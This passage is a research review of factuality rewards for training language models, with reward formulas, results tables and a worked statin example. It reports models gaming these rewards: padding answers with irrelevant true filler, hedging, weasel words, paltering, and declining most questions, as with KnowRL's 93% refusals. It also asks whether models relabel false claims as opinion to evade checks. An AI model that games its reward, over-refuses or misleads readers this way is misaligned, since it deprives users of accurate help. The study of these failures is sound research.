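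Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, come closer to advice, since 3,000 of their 13,000 training requests ask for help with a decision. A language model writes weighted criteria for each request, and another program writes code to test exact requirements such as length. The reward is

R = (criteria score + code score + α · overall score) / (2 + α)

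with the code score left out, and the 2 replaced by 1, if a request has no exact requirements. Four models trained with this reward gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average across five tests of writing and following instructions. As a way of choosing the better of two answers, it was less helpful for facts. With one Qwen model as judge, accuracy rose by 19.4 points on precise instructions but by 6.2 on factuality.

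A reward can also directly penalise the judgments that remain once the checkable claims are separated out. In one stage of its training, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) sums a relevance score, the share of claims that a judge considers verifiable, and the share that match the model's own reasoning. If the judge counted "that benefit is worth a daily pill" as an unverifiable claim, leaving it out would increase the reward.

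### Two statin answers under three rules

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two answers. Take a short answer with the three factual sentences from the original example, and assume that the verifier supports all of them. A long answer adds five more claims:

- A moderate dose lowers LDL by 30% to just under 50%.
- People on statins need blood tests.
- The American guideline recommends a statin at this level of risk.
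- Severe muscle damage affects 3 in 1,000 people.
- NICE tells doctors to offer a statin from a risk of 5%.

The last two are false, because NICE's figures are 3 in 10,000 and 10%. Both answers end with the same advice. We also assume that each claim is one relevant clause, that the verifier judges every claim correctly, and that the judge prefers the long answer, but not the short one, to the base model's own answer.

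| Rule | Short answer (T = 3, F = 3) | Long answer (T = 8, F = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = μ = 0 | **0.75** | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum, λ = μ = 0.1 | 0.89 | **0.96** |
| Rewards per sentence, without completeness | 2.4 | **4.4** |
| Pass or fail | **1** | 0 |

With λ at 0.1 and μ at zero, the short answer would still win the weighted sum, by 0.89 to 0.86, so the judge's preference determines the result in the second row. Under the per-sentence rule, a true and relevant sentence adds 0.8, while a false but relevant one subtracts only 0.2. The pass-or-fail rule rejects the long answer. If the model removed the two false claims, the long answer would only tie with the short one, despite having twice as many correct facts.

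### How many errors is a better answer worth?

In a weighted sum, the penalty for an error depends on the length of the answer. One more unsupported claim lowers the precision term by F / ((T + 1)(T + 2)). For the short statin answer that is 0.15, so a judge's preference that adds 0.1 doesn't make up for it. For an answer with 40 claims, 36 of them supported, the penalty is about 0.02, and the same preference outweighs five extra errors. A judge that prefers long answers therefore also reduces the penalty for each error, because it encourages the model to write longer answers.

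The nominal weights can be misleading for other reasons. RewardAgent gives every part a weight of 1, but a part whose scores vary widely still has more influence than one whose scores barely change. Weng and colleagues put all their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 to limit this problem. Amatya and colleagues found that the factuality term in one reward, FactGRPO, outweighed the relevance term so much that the total rose with the number of filler claims. In another, KnowRL, two of the three terms had no effect on open questions. The factuality term needed a Wikipedia page title, which such questions don't have, and the format term needed tags that the model never wrote.

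Under a pass-or-fail rule, an answer with one error scores zero, and so does an answer with several. The rule therefore does little to encourage removing just one of several errors. If all the answers in a GRPO group fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

A gate also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. Suppose an answer makes ten accurate claims and the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The precision term falls by about 0.05 on average, but the chance of passing falls to 60%. If every passing answer outranks every failing one, a high preference score can't compensate in the other 40% of cases. For advice, this would often rank a bare but safe answer above a thorough one that the verifier had wrongly rejected.

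A weighted sum lets good advice make up for a serious factual error as well as a trivial one. Overstating the risk of severe muscle damage tenfold lowers the score no more than getting the LDL range wrong. Checklists and weighted criteria can penalize the serious error more, provided that someone decides in advance which facts matter most to the person asking.

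## What did models learn when trained on these rewards?

Two teams report that reinforcement learning with a factuality reward cut the share of false or unsupported claims in a model's answers by about two-fifths. A third team then tried to reproduce five such methods and found almost no gain. As a side effect, models also learned to pad their answers with true but irrelevant facts, keep to generalities, write less, or decline to answer, depending on the reward.

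### True claims that don't answer the question

Chen and colleagues at Meta started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first had the model write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. They then trained it on 4,000 more questions, using the weighted sum of precision, detail and a judge's preference as the reward. They tested it on six sets of factual questions and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's. A win rate above 50% means GPT-4o usually preferred the trained model's answers.

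| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
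| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers much more accurate, but GPT-4o judged them worse than the originals. Adding a small reward for detail raised precision further, even though more claims usually mean more mistakes. The team read the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question, as in the answer about Leon Wildes that turned into an account of immigration law. Such statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and detail.

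The judge largely fixed this. With a weight of only 0.1, it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. When the team also increased the weight on detail to 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again, so their main model has no detail term.

The 54.4% is an average over six different tests. The win rate was 65.2% on LongFact, which asks for several paragraphs about a topic, but 50.4% on AlpacaFact, which contains instructions from real users. The judge's preference is also a poor measure of accuracy. In the same study, the reasoning model QwQ beat the older Qwen 2.5 in 68.0% of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 38.3% and Qwen 2.5's was 51.4%. So the win rate can be used to check whether answers have become less relevant or less pleasant to read, but not whether they are correct. It is also the only one of these measures that covers recommendations, because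 VeriScore doesn't extract them.

The team also trained a version with DPO, using pairs of answers that differed in precision. It reached almost the same precision as the main model, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs took no account of relevance, and live training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so most of the gap between DPO and the main model seems to come from the judge, and less of it from live training.

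### What a pass-or-fail reward changed

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with Binary RAR, their pass-or-fail reward, and compared it with a reward based on VeriScore and with a judge model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about other real people, places and things. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a judge model rates answers to a wide range of requests.

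| Reward used in training | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Training on the quality judge alone made the model slightly less factual. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised that judge's score by only 0.1. The two factuality rewards, VeriScore and Binary RAR, reduced hallucinations by similar amounts, but VeriScore lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. The difference was smaller for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with VeriScore but rose to 43.0 with Binary RAR.

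The model trained on VeriScore learned to write more general statements that were almost certain to be true, and to give less specific information. In the statin answer, for example, "statins affect the level of cholesterol in the blood" could safely replace the figures on how far a moderate dose lowers LDL. Each such sentence counts as a supported claim but does little to help the patient decide.

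These results don't show that Binary RAR is better than Meta's reward. The VeriScore baseline apparently had no judge of relevance, so it is closest to Meta's precision-only version, which also lost to the untrained model. The VeriScore run also stopped at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, because longer training made the model worse at other tasks. The rule of halting any run that lost more than 10% on a general test helps explain why Binary RAR did so little damage.

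Chen, Asai and colleagues tested which part of their design mattered. They kept VeriScore's claim-by-claim check but counted the claims that no source contradicted instead of those that a source supported. The model again wrote correct but less relevant statements. Converting the VeriScore result to a pass or fail at 50% precision still lowered answer quality. So did replacing the pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer with a rating from 0 to 10, because the model adapted its style to what the verifier rated highly. In these tests, the model kept its general quality only when the verifier gave the whole answer a single verdict with no partial credit.

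### Shorter answers, and what they leave out

Binary RAR cut the average number of claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the biographies lost about 16 incorrect claims each. If the model did the same with the statin answer, the patient would get a shorter text with far fewer errors and almost as many correct claims.

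This result depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. When β was 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that rarely contradicted anything, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The paper also lists 0.001 as the value for its successful 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one, so the failure probably occurred in the smaller model. If so, a value that works for one model can fail for another from the same family.

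Wang and colleagues measured more directly whether answers kept the important claims, which a count of correct claims doesn't show. They scored answers with a checklist for each question, in which the required points counted for most of the score. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with several rewards. One gave an answer 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. Another, adapted from the Meta reward, added small bonuses for detail and relevance to that score. The table lists Qwen's result first and DeepSeek's second.

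| Reward used in training | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of the checklist (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21%, 21% | 0.46, 0.36 | 16.0, 19.4 |
| Support only | 41%, 51% | 0.33, 0.16 | 11.7, 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 31%, 50% | 0.42, 0.22 | 19.9, 8.9 |
| Checklist only | 10%, 15% | 0.55, 0.53 | 36.0, 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27%, 38% | 0.50, 0.46 | 24.9, 17.8 |

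Rewarding support alone made the DeepSeek model more than twice as likely to write an answer with no unsupported sentence, but the model also lost more than half its coverage. In early runs its answers shrank within a few training steps, so the team added a penalty for answers too short to judge. The model still made fewer than half as many claims as before. The bonuses for detail and relevance restored much of what Qwen had lost, but very little of what DeepSeek had lost.

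Training on support also made Qwen worse at tasks with few facts to check. In a creative-writing test, a judge preferred Qwen's text to a fixed competitor's 20.8% of the time before training, 10.8% after training on support, and 37.6% after training on the checklist alone.

Language models wrote the checklists for both training and testing, so the coverage scores are probably too high for the models that had checklists in their reward. That can't explain why training on support pushed coverage below its starting point. One likely reason this result differs from Binary RAR's is that Wang and colleagues failed an answer for any unsupported sentence, whereas Binary RAR failed it only for a contradiction. Models gain more from cutting sentences when a lack of evidence is enough to fail an answer. But the two studies also used different training questions, so this explanation is a guess.

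*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that improved on its checklist while its answers became less precise, relevant and concise, none of which the checklist mentioned. Strong judges scored the trained model higher when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model when they judged the answers as a whole. A more accurate verifier reduced this preference but didn't eliminate it. For the statin question, a checklist that includes muscle pain would discourage the model from leaving it out, but wouldn't stop it from adding doubtful claims about other things.

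### Learning to say "I don't know"

Binary RAR gives full marks to an answer of "I don't know", and the 8-billion-parameter model that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with it learned to give that answer often. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things that range from famous to obscure, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell by about 44 percentage points, from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell by about two, from roughly 20% to 18.0%.

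When told to guess anyway, the model was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had made it better at declining questions it would probably have got wrong, without making it worse at answering.

Other rewards produced refusal on a scale that made the model useless. Amatya and colleagues, whose October 2026 study reproduced five methods for making models more factual, examined the released version of one called KnowRL. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

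2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is more than 1 only when *p* is above two-thirds. On hard questions, the best policy is nearly always to decline.

The released model declined 93.0% of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short and difficult facts, while the model it started from declined 10.2%. Correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy on the published measure still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because that measure leaves out refusals. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training, four runs ended with the model declining almost everything. In a fifth run, which combined preliminary training on examples with the lower learning rate stated in the original paper, the model almost never refused during training.

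The choice of measure can hide the problem in longer answers too. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a long answer as accurate if all its claims are correct or if it is a refusal that contains no claims. A model that refused every question this way would score 100%. F1@K instead gives a refusal zero. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B to abstain lowered its average F1@K on long answers from 65.6 to 30.2.

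Either answering in full or declining entirely suits questions with a single short answer better than requests for advice. A model with low confidence about how often statins cause muscle pain may still be able to state correctly that they lower LDL, and declining the whole request would withhold that information too.

### Five methods, tested again

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method as its inventors had described it. Besides KnowRL, they chose these four:

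- **FLAME**, which trains on separate factual and preference pairs. They rebuilt it at its original size of 70 billion parameters, with substitutes for reward models that the inventors never released. It beat ordinary preference training by 2.6 points on biographies, against 5.6 in the original paper. But a judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with a published 51.2%, so the claim that it costs no helpfulness didn't hold up.
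- **FactAlign**, which labels answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable according to their factuality. The released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it came from. A smaller model that they trained themselves lost 2.6 points, possibly because they omitted the general conversation data in the original mix.
- **FAITH**, which estimates whether the model knows an answer and writes the estimate into the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised precision by 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 in the matching published test.
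- **FactGRPO**, their name for the method from Chen and colleagues at Meta. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. The published rise was from 25.9% to 47.1%.

They then trained all five on the same Llama model that Meta had used. To save computing power, they trained only adapters, small sets of weights added to the model, and left its original weights unchanged.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision on biographies | Precision on AlpacaFact | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
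|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its biographies average only three words, down from 274 before training. The drop came from the first stage of training, not from reinforcement learning. The first stage uses the short official answers to quiz questions, and the model was already writing three-word biographies by the end of that stage.

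FactGRPO's drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, has a similar cause. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after the preliminary training on example answers, before the factuality reward was applied. Across the benchmark, the reward stage changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points, and no change was statistically significant.

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies and counting only relevant claims. FAITH's precision was higher, but only because its answers were tiny. FactGRPO's F1@K rose by 0.017.

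### Did the reward teach the model to add filler?

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in about two-fifths of the biographies from each method that wrote long ones. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the FactGRPO model said that it had no information about him, described what garden designers do, and named a few famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. For a humorist named Shaolin, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

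These examples show that the reward gives credit for filler, but they are weaker evidence that training on the reward caused the filler. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the range for the methods with long answers. The untrained model also wrote plenty of it. When irrelevant claims no longer counted, the untrained model's precision on biographies dropped by 6.8 points, while FactGRPO's dropped by 4.1. On AlpacaFact, FactGRPO's precision dropped more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model.

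Another test supports the same conclusion. Amatya and colleagues scored each model's answers with each method's reward, and only two of the five rewards gave the highest scores to the model trained on them. FactGRPO's reward was one of the two, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check. The researchers conclude that the rewards measure length, format or brevity more than factuality. But a model that has barely learned to raise its own reward gives little evidence of how it would behave if it had learned to. Meta's own comparison is more informative. In it, adding the detail term raised the number of supported claims by eight per answer and lowered the win rate by nearly seven points.

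### How much depends on the scoring

Meta's team and Amatya and colleagues started from the same model and used the same fact-checking tool, but they report different precision on biographies before any training. Meta's team reports 25.9%, and Amatya and colleagues report 35.8%. The difference may come from the different sets of names they used or from changes in search results over time. This gap of about ten points is larger than almost any effect in the common benchmark.

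Amatya and colleagues examined this problem by changing one part of the scoring at a time.

Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search lowered precision by about 20 points for every method with long answers, a far larger effect than the choice of training method had. It also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, so whether FactGRPO appeared to work depended on which evidence was used.

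**The extractor.** Running it twice on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.

Two of the authors also checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. The sample contained 50 claims from each of the six models, with equal numbers that the program had accepted and rejected. Both thought that 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all. They agreed on 78% of the verdicts about web evidence, with a kappa of 0.50. VeriScore's 84% agreement with people leaves out the claims on which the two disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

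The audit also suggests that the filler figures are too high. The program that sorted claims by relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant, so almost half of what it called filler in the audit may have been useful.

### Which results to believe

The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues doesn't refute Meta's result. They ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as in the published run, and trained an adapter instead of the whole model. The reward stayed almost flat. They say the run tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method. They trained each method only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. Their evidence on scoring is much stronger, where they could compare different checks of the same answers.

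Meta's gain of 23.1 points is too large to be explained by noise in the extractor. To reduce the risk of misleading results, the team used one set of models to check claims during training and another in the final tests. But both sets followed VeriScore's procedure, so a weakness in it could raise both scores. No human checked the results because the team estimated that this would cost about $4 per answer. The 300-claim audit is mildly reassuring, since the claims VeriScore accepted were nearly always supported. But those claims came from lightly trained models, which had little opportunity to learn to exploit its flaws.

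Other teams' results give both methods some support. Chen, Asai and colleagues had no stake in VeriScore as a reward, but found that it cut their larger model's hallucination rate from 61.9% to 40.6%. *Only Say What You Know* reran the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR as baselines for its own method and scored the models by F1@K.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
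| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |

Both rewards raised the Llama model's score by more than six points and had little effect on the others. The results for Qwen3-8B are hard to reconcile with the original study of Binary RAR, which used the same model. In that study, biographies kept nearly all their correct claims and lost three-quarters of the incorrect ones. With K at 20, such a change would raise F1@K from about 0.35 to 0.51. In the rerun, the score on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1. Researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, which could explain part of the difference. The method might also work only with particular training questions or settings.

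Long training on a factuality reward can probably make a model state fewer unsupported claims, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and it may not appear in a new model. The evidence for side effects is more consistent, because the teams who built these rewards report them too. Meta's team and Chen, Asai and colleagues both found that a claim-by-claim reward made answers less relevant, and Wang and colleagues found that a strict support test made two models' answers shorter.

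## Do models move content into the part that is checked least?

Trained models have avoided rejected claims by shortening their answers, padding them with filler and declining to answer. They could also relabel a factual claim, rewording it so that nobody checks it as a fact, which would be harder to notice. Factual precision would rise while readers kept forming the same false beliefs. No published experiment appears to have measured relabelling under a claim-level factuality reward, but the reward gives models an incentive to do it, and studies of image captions, preference training and fact-checked politicians provide some indirect evidence.

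### Six ways to reword a false claim

A good verifier should reject the claim "Statins damage memory," because the blinded trials found no significant excess of memory problems. The table lists six rewordings of the claim and the likely result for each with an extractor like VeriScore, which Song and colleagues designed to ignore advice and subjective opinions.

| Form | Rewording | Likely result |
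|---|---|---|
| Opinion | I think statins are bad for the memory. | The extractor drops it. |
| Hedge | Statins may damage memory. | The verifier accepts it, because product labels list memory problems. |
| Attribution | Many doctors say that statins damage memory. | The verifier accepts it if it finds such doctors. |
| Vagueness | Statins can take a toll on the mind. | The extractor drops it, or the verifier accepts it. |
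| Advice that presupposes a fact | Stay off statins to protect your memory. | The extractor drops it. |
| Arrangement | Statin labels list memory problems. Your job depends on a good memory. | The verifier accepts the first sentence, and the extractor drops the second. |

A patient could read any of these and conclude that statins harm memory. An honest adviser might also say some of them. "Statins may damage memory" would be reasonable if the evidence were unclear, and it can be useful to know what doctors say. A rewording counts as relabelling when it escapes the check but leaves the reader with much the same belief. This can happen without intent, because training makes high-scoring wordings more common.

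Opinions and advice usually disappear from the list of claims. Hedged and attributed statements often stay on it, but as weaker claims that the verifier accepts. This difference affects how much the model gains.

### When does rewording raise the reward?

Suppose an answer makes 12 claims (T) and the verifier supports eight of them (F). The precision term in the reward that Chen and colleagues used at Meta, F / (T + 1), is then 8/13, or 0.615. The table shows what happens if the model changes one of the four rejected claims.

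| What the model does with the false claim | F | T | F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it as a fact | 8 | 12 | 0.615 |
| Deletes it | 8 | 11 | 0.667 |
| Rewords it so that the extractor drops it | 8 | 11 | 0.667 |
| Weakens it until the verifier accepts it | 9 | 12 | 0.692 |
| Replaces it with a true filler claim | 9 | 12 | 0.692 |

Rewording the claim as an opinion raises the claim-checking term exactly as much as deleting it does. But the reworded answer still covers the subject, so the judge may score it higher on the preference term.

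The model can't know in advance which claims the verifier will reject. Let F and T now count only the *other* claims in the answer, and let *p* be the chance that the verifier would support this one. Getting the extractor to drop the claim gains

[F / (T + 1) − p] / (T + 2)

The threshold is therefore the same as for adding a claim, and getting a claim dropped raises the expected reward only when *p* is below F / (T + 1). In the example, the verifier supports eight of the other 11 claims, so turning a claim into an opinion does not raise the expected reward if its chance of passing is above 67%, or 59% with the detail term at λ = 0.1.

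Weakening a claim has no such threshold. If the weaker version has a chance *p*′ of passing, expected reward changes by (*p*′ − *p*) / (T + 2), so it rises whenever the weaker version is more likely to pass. A model could raise its expected reward by replacing "A moderate dose lowers LDL by 30% to just under 50%" with "Statins can lower LDL", even if the original figure was probably right.

The judge can discourage both. Hosking and colleagues found that raters tend to like confident answers, so adding "I think" may reduce the model's preference reward. If μ is 0.1, relabelling a claim that is certain to fail gains 0.051 in precision. To cancel this, the judge would have to be 51 percentage points less likely to prefer the reworded answer. For a claim with an even chance of passing, 13 points would be enough. A judge that favours confident answers should therefore prevent relabelling much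 more often for borderline claims than for false ones.

Amatya and colleagues showed that the Meta reward gives filler full credit, so a model gains more by replacing a false claim with filler than by relabelling the claim as an opinion. This may be one reason researchers have seen filler in trained models' answers. A better judge of relevance would reduce the reward for filler, and relabelling could then become the best option left.

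These gains are small, but GRPO makes an answer's wording more likely whenever the answer scores above its group's average. Training can reinforce such wordings only if the model already produces them, which it probably does often. *Just the Facts* (2026) classified the claims an AI made in conversations meant to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Only 47.4% were specific empirical claims, while 15.2% were general or underspecified and 24.1% were minimal remarks that nobody could judge true or false.

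### What economic theory predicts

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991). An employer wants two kinds of work but can measure only one, and more effort on one makes effort on the other harder. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. If the worker would do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, the best rate of pay for the measured work is

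α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ² · K)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured work. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the worker's cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured work becomes more tiring. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and K is a positive number that depends on the worker's costs.

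Suppose the measurement has no noise, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0.8 and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5. The best rate is then 0.6, whereas it would be 1 if the tasks didn't compete. If B₂ were 2, the best rate would be zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage.

A short answer has limited room, and each training step can improve only so much, even though a language model doesn't get tired. If the theory carries over, developers should put less weight on factuality when the judgment in an answer matters more and competes more strongly with the facts for space. They could raise that weight again if they measured the judgment better.

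The analogy with Holmström and Milgrom's worker is imperfect. The worker neglects the unmeasured task, which for a model would mean making careless recommendations. A model that relabels checkable claims as judgment also moves content out of the measured part. The judgment part is still partly measured, since the judge reads it.

### Hedging in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write detailed descriptions of images. For each image, a judge model compares the trained model's caption with one by Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences, and checks each against the image. It then gives every error a severity. In one version, the reward is

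R = 1 − (sum of the severity weights of the model's errors) / (highest weight × number of differences)

If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of full marks, because a short or noncommittal caption could otherwise get a perfect score.

The designers treat hedging as a known way to exploit this kind of reward. The judge's instructions count "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image clearly shows which is right, but allow it when the image is unclear. They also count vague descriptions of readable text, such as "several Chinese characters". A separate penalty then multiplies the reward by

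exp(−c · max(0, n_amb − n_free))

A program calculates n_amb by counting phrases such as "perhaps", "might be", "appears", "about" and "hard to tell", and alternatives such as two colours joined by "or". The number of hedges allowed without penalty, n_free, is one per 90 words, rounded down. With c at 0.1, one hedge beyond n_free reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%.

The appendix uses 160 images to compare models trained with and without this penalty. The model trained without it used 1.75 of the listed hedges per 100 words, and the model trained with it used 0.89. The penalty made little difference to false claims, which averaged 1.60 per caption without it and 1.52 with it, or to missing facts, which averaged 0.76 and 0.80.

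So the penalty reduces the phrases it counts. The comparison doesn't show that claim-level training increased hedging, because the study gives no rate for the model before reinforcement learning, and that rate may have been 1.75 or higher. *ClaimDiff-RL* also acknowledges that models might hedge in ways that a count of listed phrases misses. Captions are an easy case too, because the evidence is in the image and there is no advice to hide a claim in.

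### Evidence from other kinds of training

For text, the closest result comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues, who trained a model on VeriScore and found that it learned to make more general statements. This resembles the vague form of relabelling, but the extractor still counted those statements and the verifier marked them as supported. The model had therefore switched to safer claims within the part that is checked.

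In one case, hedging clearly grew during training. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video search unrelated to the claim filter Core, trained a model to rewrite users' search queries. In a pilot, the model learned to add clauses naming several things the user might want. The program that scored relevance had a mild bias towards overlapping keywords, so a broader query matched more of the videos that people had clicked on. The program also read only the first part of each query, up to a fixed length, so text past that point did not affect the score. The team responded with penalties for length and for exceeding the limit. A search query doesn't assert anything, so this isn't relabelling, but it shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to hedge when the scorer rewards hedging.

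Preference training has produced several kinds of evasive language. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants, and a language model labelled four kinds of misleading language in their answers. These included weasel words, such as "many experts say" and "it could be argued", and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as in the arrangement of sentences about statin labels. The researchers also estimated how much each kind changed the benefit users got from their purchases, where a negative number means a worse outcome.

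| Kind of language | Increase after RLHF | Effect on the user's outcome before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

A fact-checker would penalise many of the unverified claims but miss most paltering and many weasel words. If preference training already encourages both, adding a factuality reward might push a model further towards them. If it did, paltering would probably be the bigger problem, because it did the most harm to users after training, while weasel words no longer had a significant effect. Nobody seems to have tested preference training combined with a factuality reward for this.

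The same experiment contains evidence against a general shift towards hedging. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, the original Llama 3 model disclosed this 62.3% of the time and claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time. After RLHF, those figures were 9.7% and 84.5%. Rewarding satisfaction had made the model much more likely to make claims it had no information to support. In a combined reward, the preference score may therefore encourage confident claims while the factuality score discourages risky ones, and the result would depend on their weights.

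The labels are also uncertain. People hardly agreed on which answers contained misleading language (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03–0.18), although the language model matched their majority view in 70–90% of cases. The increases were much smaller on the study's other two tests, at about 4–10%.

### What fact-checked politicians did

The best evidence that checking can change what people say comes from a field experiment in Italy. For *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with Pagella Politica, the country's leading fact-checking organisation. They followed the public statements of 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had made a false statement the week before. Pagella Politica then published a check of one such statement and tagged the politician on Twitter.

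Politicians whose statements had been checked made fewer false statements afterwards than the other politicians, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect lasted up to eight weeks. They didn't make detectably more or fewer correct statements. They made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of their statements was unverifiable. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that politicians may use ambiguous language to avoid scrutiny.

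This is close to what the algebra predicts for models. Silence or unverifiable statements replace false claims, and correct claims don't increase. But the researchers counted statements by type and didn't track individual claims. A politician who stopped making false claims about immigration figures and talked about national pride instead would produce the same pattern without rewording any claim.

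Only ten politicians received a check, so the effect could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,100 times, each time pretending that Pagella Politica had checked other politicians who could have been chosen. None of these placebo tests produced an effect as large as the real one. But politicians in the placebo tests also made fewer false statements on average, with a drop less than half the size of the real one, so some of the real drop may reflect a return to normal after a bad week.

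A politician who retreats into unverifiable talk does not stand out, because only 2,257 of the 62,918 statements (3.6%) across the experiment, a pilot and an observational study were verifiable. A model in training faces different pressure, because the program checks every answer and the model has no reputation to protect. The Italian results make relabelling by models more plausible but do not show how common it would be.

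### An experiment that would detect relabelling

The main difficulty is that a model can write the same sentence whether it is expressing honest doubt or relabelling a checkable claim as judgment. A model that learns to say "I think" before claims it often gets wrong may have become better at expressing uncertainty. To separate the two, a developer could change only how strictly it checks claims labelled as judgment and see whether the model's hedging changes.

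The developer would train copies of one model on the same medical questions, with the same verifier and preference judge. For half of the copies, the extractor would drop any sentence that begins with "I think". For the other half, it would remove those two words and send the rest of the sentence to the verifier. If the model used the phrase only to express doubt, the phrase should appear about equally often in both groups. If it became more common only in the first group, where it prevents a check, the loophole would be the likely cause. The developer could repeat the test for "may", for "many doctors say" and for facts presupposed by advice. Training some copies without a factuality reward would show how much the preference score contributes.

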